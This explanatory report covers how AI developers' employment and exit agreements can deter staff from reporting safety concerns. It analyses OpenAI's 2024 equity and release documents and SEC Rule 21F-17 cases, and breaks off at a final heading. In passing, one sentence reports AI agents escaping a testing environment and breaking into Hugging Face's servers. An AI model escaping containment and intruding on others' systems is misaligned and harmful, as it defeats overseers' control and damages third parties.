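# Reviewing AI developers' employment agreements for clauses that deter staff from reporting safety concerns

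## Which contract terms can keep staff from reporting safety concerns

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, have employment contracts much like those of other technology firms, covering pay, inventions, confidentiality, company shares and the terms on which people leave. Some of these terms can discourage an employee from reporting that a model is dangerous or that managers skipped a safety test, even at a company whose whistleblowing policy invites such reports. A *deterrent clause* is a contract or policy term that would make a reasonable employee less willing to report a safety concern, whether or not a court would enforce it. An auditor looks for these clauses by collecting the documents that staff sign, comparing them with stated rules and checking what the company does in practice.

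Employees' reports matter because employees are usually the ones who know about safety problems. In at least 90% of the cases that *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) draws on, the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index in which 14 developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

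The definition leaves enforceability aside because an employee deciding whether to speak has to rely on the text she signed, without a court ruling on it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says that broad confidentiality agreements can be a powerful deterrent even when a court might refuse to uphold them.

### What one employee signs

Take an invented safety researcher, Ines, who joins an invented developer, Northmoor. The Northmoor clauses quoted here are invented too.

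Her first contract may come before she has the job. Anyone who applies to OpenAI accepts OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* by submitting the application. An arbitration agreement is a promise to take disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. OpenAI's list of covered disputes includes whistleblowing and retaliation, and applicants also give up class actions, in which many employees sue together. Northmoor's version is short:

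> Employee and Company will settle every dispute, including any claim of retaliation, by confidential arbitration.

If Northmoor punishes Ines for a report, she will have to argue her case where no colleague or journalist can follow it.

The law firm Orrick (2022) publishes a model offer letter for start-ups. A new hire who signs it agrees to sign a separate confidentiality and inventions agreement, follow all company policies as the company changes them, and accept arbitration. In return, she gets a salary and, usually, equity that vests over four years, with a quarter vesting after the first year and 1/48 of the total each month after that.

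The confidentiality agreement contains a *nondisclosure clause*, a promise not to reveal information that the employer treats as confidential. Breadth is normal here, and lawyers recommend it. The advice to employers in Knobbe Martens' *Vendor and Employee Agreements* (2022) is to define confidential information very broadly and in any form. Under Wharton's *Sample X NonCompetition Agreement* (2018) the duty lasts during employment and "at all times thereafter", covers information whether or not anyone marked it confidential, and yields only to an officer's written approval or the needs of the job. Northmoor's clause is of the same kind:

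> Employee will not disclose any information about the Company's models, research or operations that the Company has not itself published.

That wording covers a failed safety test and the date management learned of it. Ines needs a *carve-out*, wording that exempts certain disclosures, such as reports to a regulator, from a restriction. Real documents do contain carve-outs, but their scope varies. The one in Orrick's letter protects communication with government bodies about an actual or potential "violation of law", while OpenAI's carve-out for reports to agencies has no such limit. Each limits only the arbitration agreement that contains it, so neither would loosen a nondisclosure clause that Ines signed in a separate document.

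The equity documents matter more as the years pass. *Vested equity* means shares or share-like units that the employee has already earned under the vesting schedule. Northmoor is a private company, so Ines can't sell hers on a stock exchange. She depends on a *tender offer*, an organised sale in which equity holders may sell to approved buyers. Northmoor may also have a *repurchase right*, which lets it buy back her equity, sometimes at a price it sets, and a *clawback* power, which lets it cancel or recover pay or equity that she has already earned.

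> The Company may cancel any holder's units, vested or unvested, if the holder acts against the Company's interests. It may repurchase a former employee's units at a price the Board chooses, and may decide who takes part in any tender offer.

Although this clause doesn't mention speech, Ines will still wonder whether a letter to a regulator counts as acting against the company's interests, and who decides that.

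During employment she also clicks through policy acknowledgements, short confirmations that she has read the handbook, the security rules or the media policy and will obey them. Few people think of these as contracts. At Northmoor one of them reads:

> I will refer all contact with journalists, officials and outside researchers to the Communications team.

A regulator's investigator is an official, so Ines would have to tell Communications before she answered him.

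The last document is the *separation agreement*, a contract signed on leaving, in which the employee usually makes promises in exchange for pay or other benefits. Three of these promises are especially relevant. A *release of claims* is a promise not to sue over past events. A *nondisparagement clause* is a promise not to criticise the employer, which can cover even true statements based on public facts. An *award waiver* is a promise to give up any money that a government whistleblower programme might pay.

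> Employee releases all claims against the Company, waives any award for a report to a government agency, and will never make a statement that could harm the Company's reputation. Employee will keep the existence of this Agreement secret.

By signing the release, she gives up her legal claims over retaliation that has already happened. The waiver leaves her free to report but takes away money that might have supported her afterwards. The nondisparagement promise would stop her from saying publicly that Northmoor's safeguards are weak, even if she relied only on Northmoor's own publications.

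An auditor who reads only exit papers can miss a nondisparagement clause that an employee signed earlier. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left Google in October 2026, published one from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

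### Four routes from a clause to silence

Nondisclosure clauses prohibit staff from revealing information, and nondisparagement clauses prohibit them from criticising the company. An employee bound by both can say very little, because they may not reveal a test result or criticise the company even without revealing it. Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain found lifetime nondisparagement clauses in their contracts. One of them doubted that the clause was legally enforceable but expected it to silence colleagues anyway, and said that if not enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". A Google executive has since told staff that the company will not enforce it against people who leave.

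Other terms, such as clawbacks, repurchase rights and exclusion from tender offers, permit speech but let the company penalize it financially. They can deter employees even if the company never uses them, because employees know what they could lose. In the best-known case, Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit terms in 2024 and so put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a report, even if the company would eventually lose.

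Arbitration and confidential settlements are a third way that contracts can discourage reporting. They hide earlier disputes, which affects the next employee more than the one who signed. Suppose Ines has concerns about a model, and two people before her complained about the same problem. If both arbitrated in private and settled under a promise of secrecy, she will not find out about their complaints or what happened to them. Under OpenAI's agreement, staff have no right to notice of a class action over the claims it covers. But the agreement leaves them free to talk about claims of retaliation, which shows that how much an arbitration agreement hides depends on the secrecy terms that come with it.

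Fourth, unclear terms can deter reporting, because an employee who can't tell what she may disclose will tend to disclose less than the rules allow. Ordinary drafting produces this effect without anyone intending it. Under LACI's *Sample Proprietary Information and Inventions Agreement*, an employee who is unsure whether something is proprietary must ask her manager, who may be the person she is worried about. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also notes that staff under confidentiality agreements may fear that answering an outside reviewer's questions would breach their contract, and recommends that management spell out what the agreements cover.

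In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff were now "left guessing where the line is" on work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public accounts don't show who is right about the conduct, but they show that people who worked under the policies disagreed with the company about whether the policies were clear. An auditor can test this by asking current staff what they think they may share. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic has given its employees a more definite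 rule for one outside evaluator, METR, which is to share information except in listed categories such as model architectures.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law is a poor fit

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken a law. The United States has no general federal whistleblower statute for private-sector staff, only separate laws for particular industries and subjects. California has a general statute, which protects reports of legal violations. But many of the harms that worry AI safety researchers involve no legal violation at the time when a warning would be useful.

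Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that trains a leading model and learns from a routine internal test that, with a little effort, a user can get it to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but beforehand it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The legal position of an employee who loses her job for telling a government agency is also highly uncertain. Her position would be even weaker if the company had said nothing about the test, because she could not point to a false public statement.

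In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it would have been unclear whether she was protected.

Some statutes go further and protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that an employee may struggle to prove that a danger is specific, because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to establish in advance and experts disagree about them. Sayidali and colleagues answer that the phrase has been in federal law for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Both points can be true, because the standard would suit a failed test on a named model much better than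 a general fear about where the technology is heading.

To persuade a regulator, Ines also needs evidence such as test results, incident logs or internal messages. Her nondisclosure clause covers all of these, and some may be trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so this immunity, too, is unavailable if the danger is lawful. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, narrows this gap for some staff.

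### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees made this complaint publicly on 4 June 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind; six signed anonymously. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signers wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" except to the companies that might be failing to address them, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focused on illegal activity. They added that they were not the first to raise such issues. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

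1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
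4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth request, the signers want staff to keep the freedom to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and accept that staff should then use that process first. This request is the most contentious of the four because it would sometimes protect the release of real secrets. The first is the easiest to audit because it concerns the wording of contracts and the company's power over equity. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* quotes OpenAI's public reply that "rigorous debate is crucial"; the quoted statement contained no commitment to any of the four requests.

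### What an employer may properly protect

Confidentiality clauses can serve legitimate purposes, and a company would be right to ignore a review that treated every one as a gag. The clearest purpose is protecting trade secrets. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's algorithms and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one person with access to them. The public also has an interest in security, because someone who steals the weights gets the model, and a published account of a dangerous capability may help others reproduce it. Personal data needs protection too, including users' conversations, colleagues' medical or disciplinary records, and the identity of anyone who has complained. Finally, people settle disputes partly to end them. A company that pays a former employee reasonably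 wants a release of claims in return, and the employee may want privacy as much as the company does.

These interests justify only some restrictions. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo Research, an outside safety evaluator, agreed to work inside OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". An auditor can apply the same distinction to an employment contract. A nondisclosure clause can still protect real secrets if it has an exception for safety reports. A nondisparagement clause that covers true statements based on public facts protects no secrets. Its best defence is that it keeps the peace after a dispute, which might justify a promise not to reargue that dispute but hardly a lifelong ban on criticising the company's models.

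### The order of the audit

The auditor starts with her *criteria*, the rules or commitments against which she judges a document. Examples are SB 53 and *Rule 21F-17*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission rule against impeding people from contacting its staff about possible securities violations. She then gathers the documents, aiming for the whole *population*, which is every document her conclusion will cover. If there are too many to read, she takes a sample, often by *discovery sampling*, which means choosing a sample large enough that it will probably include at least one fault if faults exist at a stated rate.

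She then tests each clause, including those on equity and disputes, by asking what Ines could still report, to whom, and with what consequences for herself. Next, she examines what managers tell people who are leaving and how the company has used its powers. She rates each finding by how strongly it is likely to deter reporting and how many people it affects. Finally, the company withdraws or amends the faulty terms, and the auditor checks that everyone who signed the old version, including people who left years ago, has heard that it no longer binds them.

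## What OpenAI's exit documents said in 2024

The best-documented deterrent clauses at an AI developer come from OpenAI, because former employees gave their exit papers to a journalist. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Five days later, the news site Vox published her second report, along with key documents. The arrangement was spread across several documents, which employees encountered in stages.

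### From a release of claims to lifelong silence

OpenAI staff often get most of their expected pay as equity, which they hold as units in a separate company. The agreement for one such company, Aestas, LLC (2023), is dated 10 April 2023 and sets the usual four-year vesting schedule.

Section 7.5(c) of the agreement also requires a departing employee to deliver "a general release of claims" within 60 days of leaving, covering matters up to the date she left. If she doesn't, her units drop to zero, backdated to that date. The section contains nothing about what she may say in future.

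The next document is the resignation letter that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who had resigned. Most of it covers routine matters such as final pay, health cover and the return of laptops. In it, OpenAI also reminds anyone with vested units that they must sign a release within 60 days to keep them. OpenAI would provide the release, which let the company choose the wording.

The form it provided, headed "General Release", has 25 numbered paragraphs. It does contain a release of claims, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. It also contains these terms:

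- **Secrecy (paragraph 10).** The employee must keep the terms confidential "now and forever", except from her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If one of them tells anyone else, she is liable.
- **Nondisparagement (paragraph 14).** She may not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The paragraph has no end date and no exception for true statements.
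- **Recovery of equity (paragraph 11).** If she breaks these promises, OpenAI can take back the equity and charge her its legal costs.

In return, under paragraph 1, she keeps the units that had already vested. OpenAI offered nothing else.

An employee who refused to sign therefore risked losing her units on day 60, and one who signed risked losing them if she later criticised OpenAI. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Strictly, paragraph 10 covers the agreement's terms, not its existence, but a former employee could hardly explain her silence without revealing a term.

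Paragraphs 5 and 20 of the release still let a former employee give information to state and federal agencies, though whistleblowers later complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Neither paragraph covered warnings to the public, journalists or outside researchers.

### Seven days to sign

Under paragraph 24, the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days, although the equity terms gave her 60 days to deliver one. After the first week, she still had 53 days but no valid release to sign, unless OpenAI sent another or she wrote her own.

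Vox reported on two employees who asked OpenAI for more time to review the papers. One asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". The other asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

Most people gave in and signed. After one former employee declined the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him in new papers that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Because OpenAI is a private company, this could have left him with units he could never sell.

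The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reports in *OpenAI Fallout* that OpenAI did give way on the deadline when people challenged it. He also spoke to a lawyer who drafts such agreements and who set out to defend OpenAI's practice as mostly standard. The lawyer thought that anyone who receives equity should expect a nondisparagement clause, but called a seven-day limit highly unusual and said 21 days would be more typical.

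### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 without signing anything, according to *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024). He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. As Piper reported, he confirmed publicly that leaving without signing meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum. He believed at the time that he had lost the equity, which Sayidali and colleagues later valued at nearly $2 million.

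Because Kokotajlo refused to sign, he was not bound by the secrecy paragraph either and could talk about what OpenAI had asked of him. Mowshowitz probably overstates the case when he writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, and that this was why nobody outside the company knew about the terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online record of which former staff are free to criticise the company, mentions at least four people who report that they did not sign. Some leavers had nothing to lose by refusing, including one who explains there that he left before any of his equity had vested.

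Kokotajlo's case never showed whether OpenAI would have carried out its threat to cancel vested equity. Even if he had left on 1 April, the 60 days would have run until 31 May, and by then OpenAI had publicly promised, on 18 May, not to cancel anyone's vested equity.

### Who knew

OpenAI said it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the company's spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

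Sam Altman, the chief executive, went further on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then reported whose signatures were on the documents:

- Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company for staff equity, dated 10 April 2023, which provided for cancellation. The signature page had three signatures, all of them his.
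- Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the resignation letter.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release.

Kwon told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI elsewhere said it had caught the provision in February, yet Lightcap's signature is on exit papers with similar language from as late as 29 April. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised but did not directly answer.

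Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but a chief executive might well sign a long corporate agreement without studying its rules on withdrawal. He wouldn't have learned about the nondisparagement promise from section 7.5(c) anyway. But his statement was about the cancellation of equity, which was in the documents he signed. Either he hadn't read that part, he had forgotten it, or the statement was untrue. Mowshowitz thinks ignorance highly implausible, because lawyers don't usually add a clause this unusual without consulting anyone. The public documents don't establish what Altman knew, but they show that the company knew, since its representatives were telling departing employees in the spring of 2024 that their equity depended on signing.

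The claim that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity is weak evidence that the clause was harmless, because the threat could deter staff from criticising the company without being carried out. The claim may well be true, and neither of the two Vox reports contradicts it. On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units and released most of these staff from the non-disparagement promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

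### Would the promise have held up in court?

That may not be so. A lawyer made the argument in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, an online appeal for legal help, but warned that they were not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts.

The argument begins with consideration, which is what each side of a contract gives in exchange for the other's promise. An employer can usually impose new terms on current staff in exchange for keeping them on, because they have no right to continued employment. But an employee already has a right to her vested units, so an employer who offers to let her keep them is offering nothing new.

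The lawyer also objects that staff had no fair warning. When they were hired, they agreed to sign a "general release" on leaving, which people ordinarily understand as giving up the right to sue. A lifelong ban on criticism isn't a standard part of a general release, so staff had never agreed to the ban.

The lawyer saw two ways the argument could fail. The original contract might define "general release" more broadly than usual, or OpenAI might have added some new benefit, such as a promise not to disparage the employee in return. The published documents suggest that neither applied to a typical departing employee. Section 7.5(c) describes only a release of claims, and paragraph 1 of the release lists only units that had already vested. However, some people had mutual nondisparagement promises, which might have been easier to enforce, and OpenAI excluded them when it released former staff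 from their nondisparagement obligations.

OpenAI's equity terms required a release of claims from the start, so an employee's right to keep her units was always conditional. OpenAI could fairly have cited this to defend asking for the release, but it is a much weaker justification for the promises OpenAI added to the release.

A commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, who was not a lawyer, suggested that a departing employee could have her own lawyer draft a plain release of claims, then deliver it within the 60 days. In the commenter's view, this would meet the condition in the equity terms without a promise to stay silent. Ignoring OpenAI's papers would be a mistake, on this view, because she would have delivered no release.

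These arguments were of limited use to someone with a week to decide. Suppose that Ines, the invented researcher, holds $1 million in vested units and that her lawyer gives her a 90% chance of keeping them if she refuses to sign (both figures are also invented). Refusing would cost her $100,000 on average, before legal fees, while signing would cost her no money. She also has to choose before any court has ruled. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels the units, she has to sue to get them back, and even if she wins, she needs a tender offer to sell them.

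Signing first and challenging the agreement later was also risky. The release sent disputes to private arbitration, split the arbitrator's costs equally, and made the loser pay the winner's legal fees except where the law forbids it. Under the secrecy paragraph, a former employee whose lawyer had told her the promise was worthless could not easily tell the next person who left, because she would have had to describe the terms.

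### What an auditor would have seen

An auditor who had only some of these documents could easily have approved them. Section 7.5(c) alone would give an auditor reason to ask a question, because it lets the company cancel vested equity. Vox quotes a California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called a threat to do that "egregious and unusual". But read without the other documents, the section appears to require only a promise not to sue.

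| Document | How it looks alone | Document to pair it with | What the pair reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity agreement | Normal vesting, plus a release of claims on leaving | General Release | The "release" includes lifelong nondisparagement and secrecy |
| Resignation letter | Routine notice about pay, laptops and health cover | Equity agreement | Missing the 60-day deadline reduces vested units to zero |
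| General Release | A strict settlement in which the leaver keeps her equity | Equity agreement | The equity had already vested, so she gains nothing new |
| Emails about the deadline | Polite reminders to sign within seven days | Equity agreement | The equity terms allowed 60 days |

The equity agreement and the General Release are the most revealing pair of documents, because the penalty is in the equity agreement and the promise to stay silent is in the release. Some OpenAI staff received them years apart, and an auditor may have to get them from different departments. Whenever a contract requires someone to sign another document later, the auditor should ask for the exact version the company hands out.

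## Checking agreements against SEC Rule 21F-17

After reading OpenAI's equity agreement alongside its General Release, an auditor needs a rule to judge them by. For a US developer, Rule 21F-17 is a good place to start. The SEC has enforced it against companies' standard forms since 2015 and usually quotes the offending words in its orders, so an auditor can compare them with the contract under review.

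Rule 21F-17 is part of the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to encourage tips by paying for them. Successful whistleblowers share between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects in sanctions, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). The SEC wrote the rule, which took effect on 12 August 2011, to stop employers from obstructing potential whistleblowers.

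### What the rule forbids

The rule's main sentence begins "No person may take any action to impede an individual", and what it protects is direct contact between that individual and SEC staff over a "possible" breach of securities law. This wording comes from *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. An auditor can turn this wording into five questions.

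1. Who acted? "No person" has no exception for private companies, which matters because several leading AI developers are private. When the SEC (2023) charged Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology firm, one of its regional directors warned that the rule applied to private and public companies alike.
2. What did they do? "Any action" covers much more than contracts. The law firm guide Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023) lists earlier cases over codes of conduct, ethics manuals and training materials, and over conduct such as cutting off someone's computer access or searching personal emails for reports to the SEC.
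3. Whom did it affect? The "individual" need not be an employee. One of the largest penalties under the rule concerned a bank's clients.
4. Could it get in the way of direct contact with SEC staff? Contact through the company's lawyers isn't direct. A second paragraph of the rule lets SEC staff talk to an employee who has approached them without asking the company's lawyers for consent.
5. Is the subject a possible securities violation? Because of the word "possible", the employee doesn't have to be right.

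The rule exempts some agreements about legal work for a client, so an auditor should look separately at what in-house lawyers sign.

The five questions leave out whether the clause ever silenced anyone, because the SEC can bring charges without evidence that it did. In 2015 the SEC charged KBR because its form threatened employees with dismissal if they talked without permission. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc*, said the agency knew of no employee whom the form had kept from contacting SEC staff, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. Arnold & Porter point out that the SEC made similar statements about CBRE and Monolith. As the SEC applies the rule, OpenAI's defence that it had never used its equity clause would not be enough.

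### The faults the SEC has charged

The table groups the main cases by fault. The SEC has not always published a count of the people who signed.

| Fault | Case | Wording at issue | Signers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior company approval | KBR (2015) | No discussing an interview "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" | Not stated | $130,000 |
| Notice to the company | Activision Blizzard (2023) | Leaver must report "a disclosure obligation or request within one business day" | — | $35 million, including a separate charge about company disclosures |
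| Statement that no complaint exists | CBRE (2023) | "Employee has not filed any complaint or charges against CBRE" | 884 in 2021 and 2022 | $375,000 |
| Statement that no complaint exists | Two Sigma (2025) | Leaver states that she has filed no complaint with any government agency | — | $90 million, including separate charges about its trading models |
| Award waiver | Monolith (2023) | Leaver keeps the right to take part, but "not the right to recover money damages" | At least 22 | $225,000 |
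| Award waiver | Seven companies (September 2024) | Employees waive whistleblower awards | — | $19,500 to $1,386,000 each |
| Award waiver | Foot Locker (2026) | "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" | About 148 | $148,000 |
| Confidentiality without an SEC exemption | D. E. Shaw (2023) | No disclosure "except as may be required" by a court, regulator or government body | About 400 signed a related exit release | $10 million for both faults |
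| Confidentiality without an SEC exemption | JPMorgan (2024) | Clients could answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves | Hundreds of clients | $18 million |

KBR's form is the one an auditor is most likely to miss. Company investigators had witnesses sign it at the start of interviews about suspected misconduct. It was an enclosure in an investigations manual, and KBR's policy didn't require anyone to use it, so someone who asked the personnel department for all employment agreements might never have seen it. An AI developer that interviews staff after a leak or a failed safety test could easily have a similar form. According to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*, KBR's was the first case under the rule over a restrictive confidentiality agreement. In a later case, against Guggenheim Securities in 2021, the demand for approval was in a compliance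 manual.

Activision Blizzard, a video game company, let former staff make truthful reports to agencies without its permission, but required them to tell the company about any disclosure request within a day. Under KBR's corrected form, signers don't need authorisation to report and don't have to tell the company that they have done so.

A statement that no complaint exists is a problem for employees who have already made one. Suppose Northmoor uses the wording of CBRE, a property services company, and Ines, the invented researcher, writes to the SEC in March and leaves in June. She can sign a false statement, or refuse and lose her separation pay. If she explains why she is refusing, she reveals her report. In 2015, CBRE had added a sentence to preserve the right to file a charge with the SEC. The SEC decided that this didn't help, because the new sentence applied only to future complaints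 and the statement was about past ones.

The SEC (2023) announced that D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, had made departing employees sign a similar statement to receive deferred compensation. Littler, an employment law firm, reports that some of these payouts came to millions of dollars. As with OpenAI's vested equity, employees had been counting on the money before they saw the exit papers. Two Sigma, another investment firm, settled over the same kind of statement in January 2025, but the total penalty is a poor measure of what the clause cost the firm.

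An auditor who searches only for the word "award" can easily miss an award waiver. Monolith's agreement mentioned only "damages" and "relief", but the SEC still read it as a waiver of whistleblower awards. The wording may have had an innocent origin, since a company that has paid someone to settle a discrimination claim doesn't want to pay again when an agency wins money for her over the same events. But a whistleblower award is different, because the SEC pays it for information. In the September 2024 cases, Jason Burt, director of the SEC's Denver office, said that making employees give up awards "severely impedes would-be whistleblowers", according to Newsday. Stocktwits' *Acadia, AppFolio, AKA Brands Among 7 Publicly Listed Firms Charged By SEC* lists the seven penalties, which total $3,040,500.

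The last fault, an exception only for required disclosures, is the most common in nondisclosure clauses. D. E. Shaw's employment agreement allowed disclosures that a court or regulator required, so an employee could answer a demand from the SEC but couldn't volunteer information, as whistleblowers do. JPMorgan's brokerage business put clients who received credits or settlements of more than $1,000 in the same position, according to Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. An auditor shouldn't count the phrase "except as required by law" as an exemption for voluntary reports.

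In several of these cases the company had a general exemption for contact with government agencies. Arnold & Porter conclude that such an exemption doesn't necessarily cure a clause that contradicts it. The auditor therefore has to compare an exemption with every other promise in the document, including promises about money and about what the employee has already done.

### Foot Locker

The SEC's settlement with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, dated 22 May 2026, is the latest known order under the rule. According to *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 people signed separation agreements with an award waiver between at least July 2020 and June 2024, in return for severance pay. They were senior executives, directors, and staff in finance, legal, supply chain and operations. Foot Locker used different templates for layoffs, individual terminations and resignations, but all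 of them contained the same paragraph.

The paragraph preserved the employee's right to file a charge with the SEC or take part in an investigation, but it then waived any award that might result and any relief that an agency sought on her behalf. As with KBR, the SEC did not know of anyone who had stayed silent because of the waiver or of any attempt to enforce it. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the SEC brought the case even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors.

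Foot Locker began phasing out the waiver on its own in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, but it missed some templates, which kept the waiver until June. Lawyers' accounts differ on whether it had finished before that contact. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) says the company had removed the wording completely by then. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) dates the contact to June 2024 and says some templates were unchanged until then. The order doesn't date the contact and confirms only that the phase-out had begun earlier. Either way, a company that has corrected its main template may still be using the old clause in others, so an auditor should ask to see every template.

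The SEC charged Foot Locker even though the company no longer had shares registered with the agency by the time of the order, because Dick's Sporting Goods had bought it in September 2025. This was the first such settlement since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins. Debevoise expects the agency to bring fewer of these cases but to keep pursuing wording it considers clearly unlawful.

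Debevoise also calculate that the penalty came to exactly $1,000 per agreement, and suggest this might become a benchmark. Earlier cases don't fit it. CBRE paid about $420 per known signer, Monolith about $10,000 and D. E. Shaw $25,000. These figures are rough, since some of the counts are incomplete and D. E. Shaw's penalty covered two faults, but they still vary too much for a developer to predict what a faulty clause would cost.

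### Can wording alone impede anyone?

The best-argued objection to these cases comes from Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who dissented from the Activision Blizzard order. In *The SEC Levels Up*, Peirce (2023) points out that the rule forbids impeding people from communicating with SEC staff, but the SEC had found only that the company's wording undermined the rule's purpose. She considers these different, because many actions might slightly discourage a report without impeding it. Activision Blizzard's clause concerned notifying the company. Even if the company had enforced it, a former employee could still have talked to the SEC, and another provision in the same agreement explicitly preserved her right to do so. The SEC also didn't know of anyone the clause had stopped.

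People who stay silent because of a contract don't usually tell the SEC, so the agency would know of few or no cases even if a clause deterred reports. A lack of known cases is therefore poor evidence that a clause is harmless. The rule's text also supports the SEC, because its examples of impeding include threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and such a threat can fail to stop anyone from reporting.

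Under a notice clause, an employee must tell her employer if the SEC contacts her, so she can lose the confidentiality that the programme offers. When the SEC (2023) announced the CBRE settlement, Eric Werner, then head of its Fort Worth office, said that staff must be able to talk to the agency without compromising "their financial interests or the confidentiality protections" of the programme. That seems reason enough to object to Activision Blizzard's clause, although Peirce is right that the SEC should give its reason in the order.

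Her argument is much weaker against KBR's form, which prohibited staff from speaking without permission. Award waivers fall somewhere in between. They don't restrict what anyone may tell the SEC, but they take away the money Congress chose as the incentive to come forward, and with it much of the reason to take the risk.

Troutman Pepper Locke write that every SEC action of this kind has ended in a settlement, so no court has ruled on whether the wording in fact impedes whistleblowers. National Law Review reports that a federal court in New York rejected a challenge to the SEC's authority to make the rule, but that is a different question from how broadly "impede" applies. An auditor can therefore safely write that a notice clause matches one the SEC has penalised, but calling the clause illegal would go further than any court has.

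Other critics think the SEC is too lenient. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* argues that the SEC should treat every signed contract as a separate violation and fine the company $510,962 or $1,116,140 for each. Even at the lower figure, D. E. Shaw's roughly 400 releases would have led to a penalty of about $204 million. Otherwise, it argues, companies will treat the fines as an ordinary expense. A payment like Foot Locker's would be negligible for a developer with billions in revenue.

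### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

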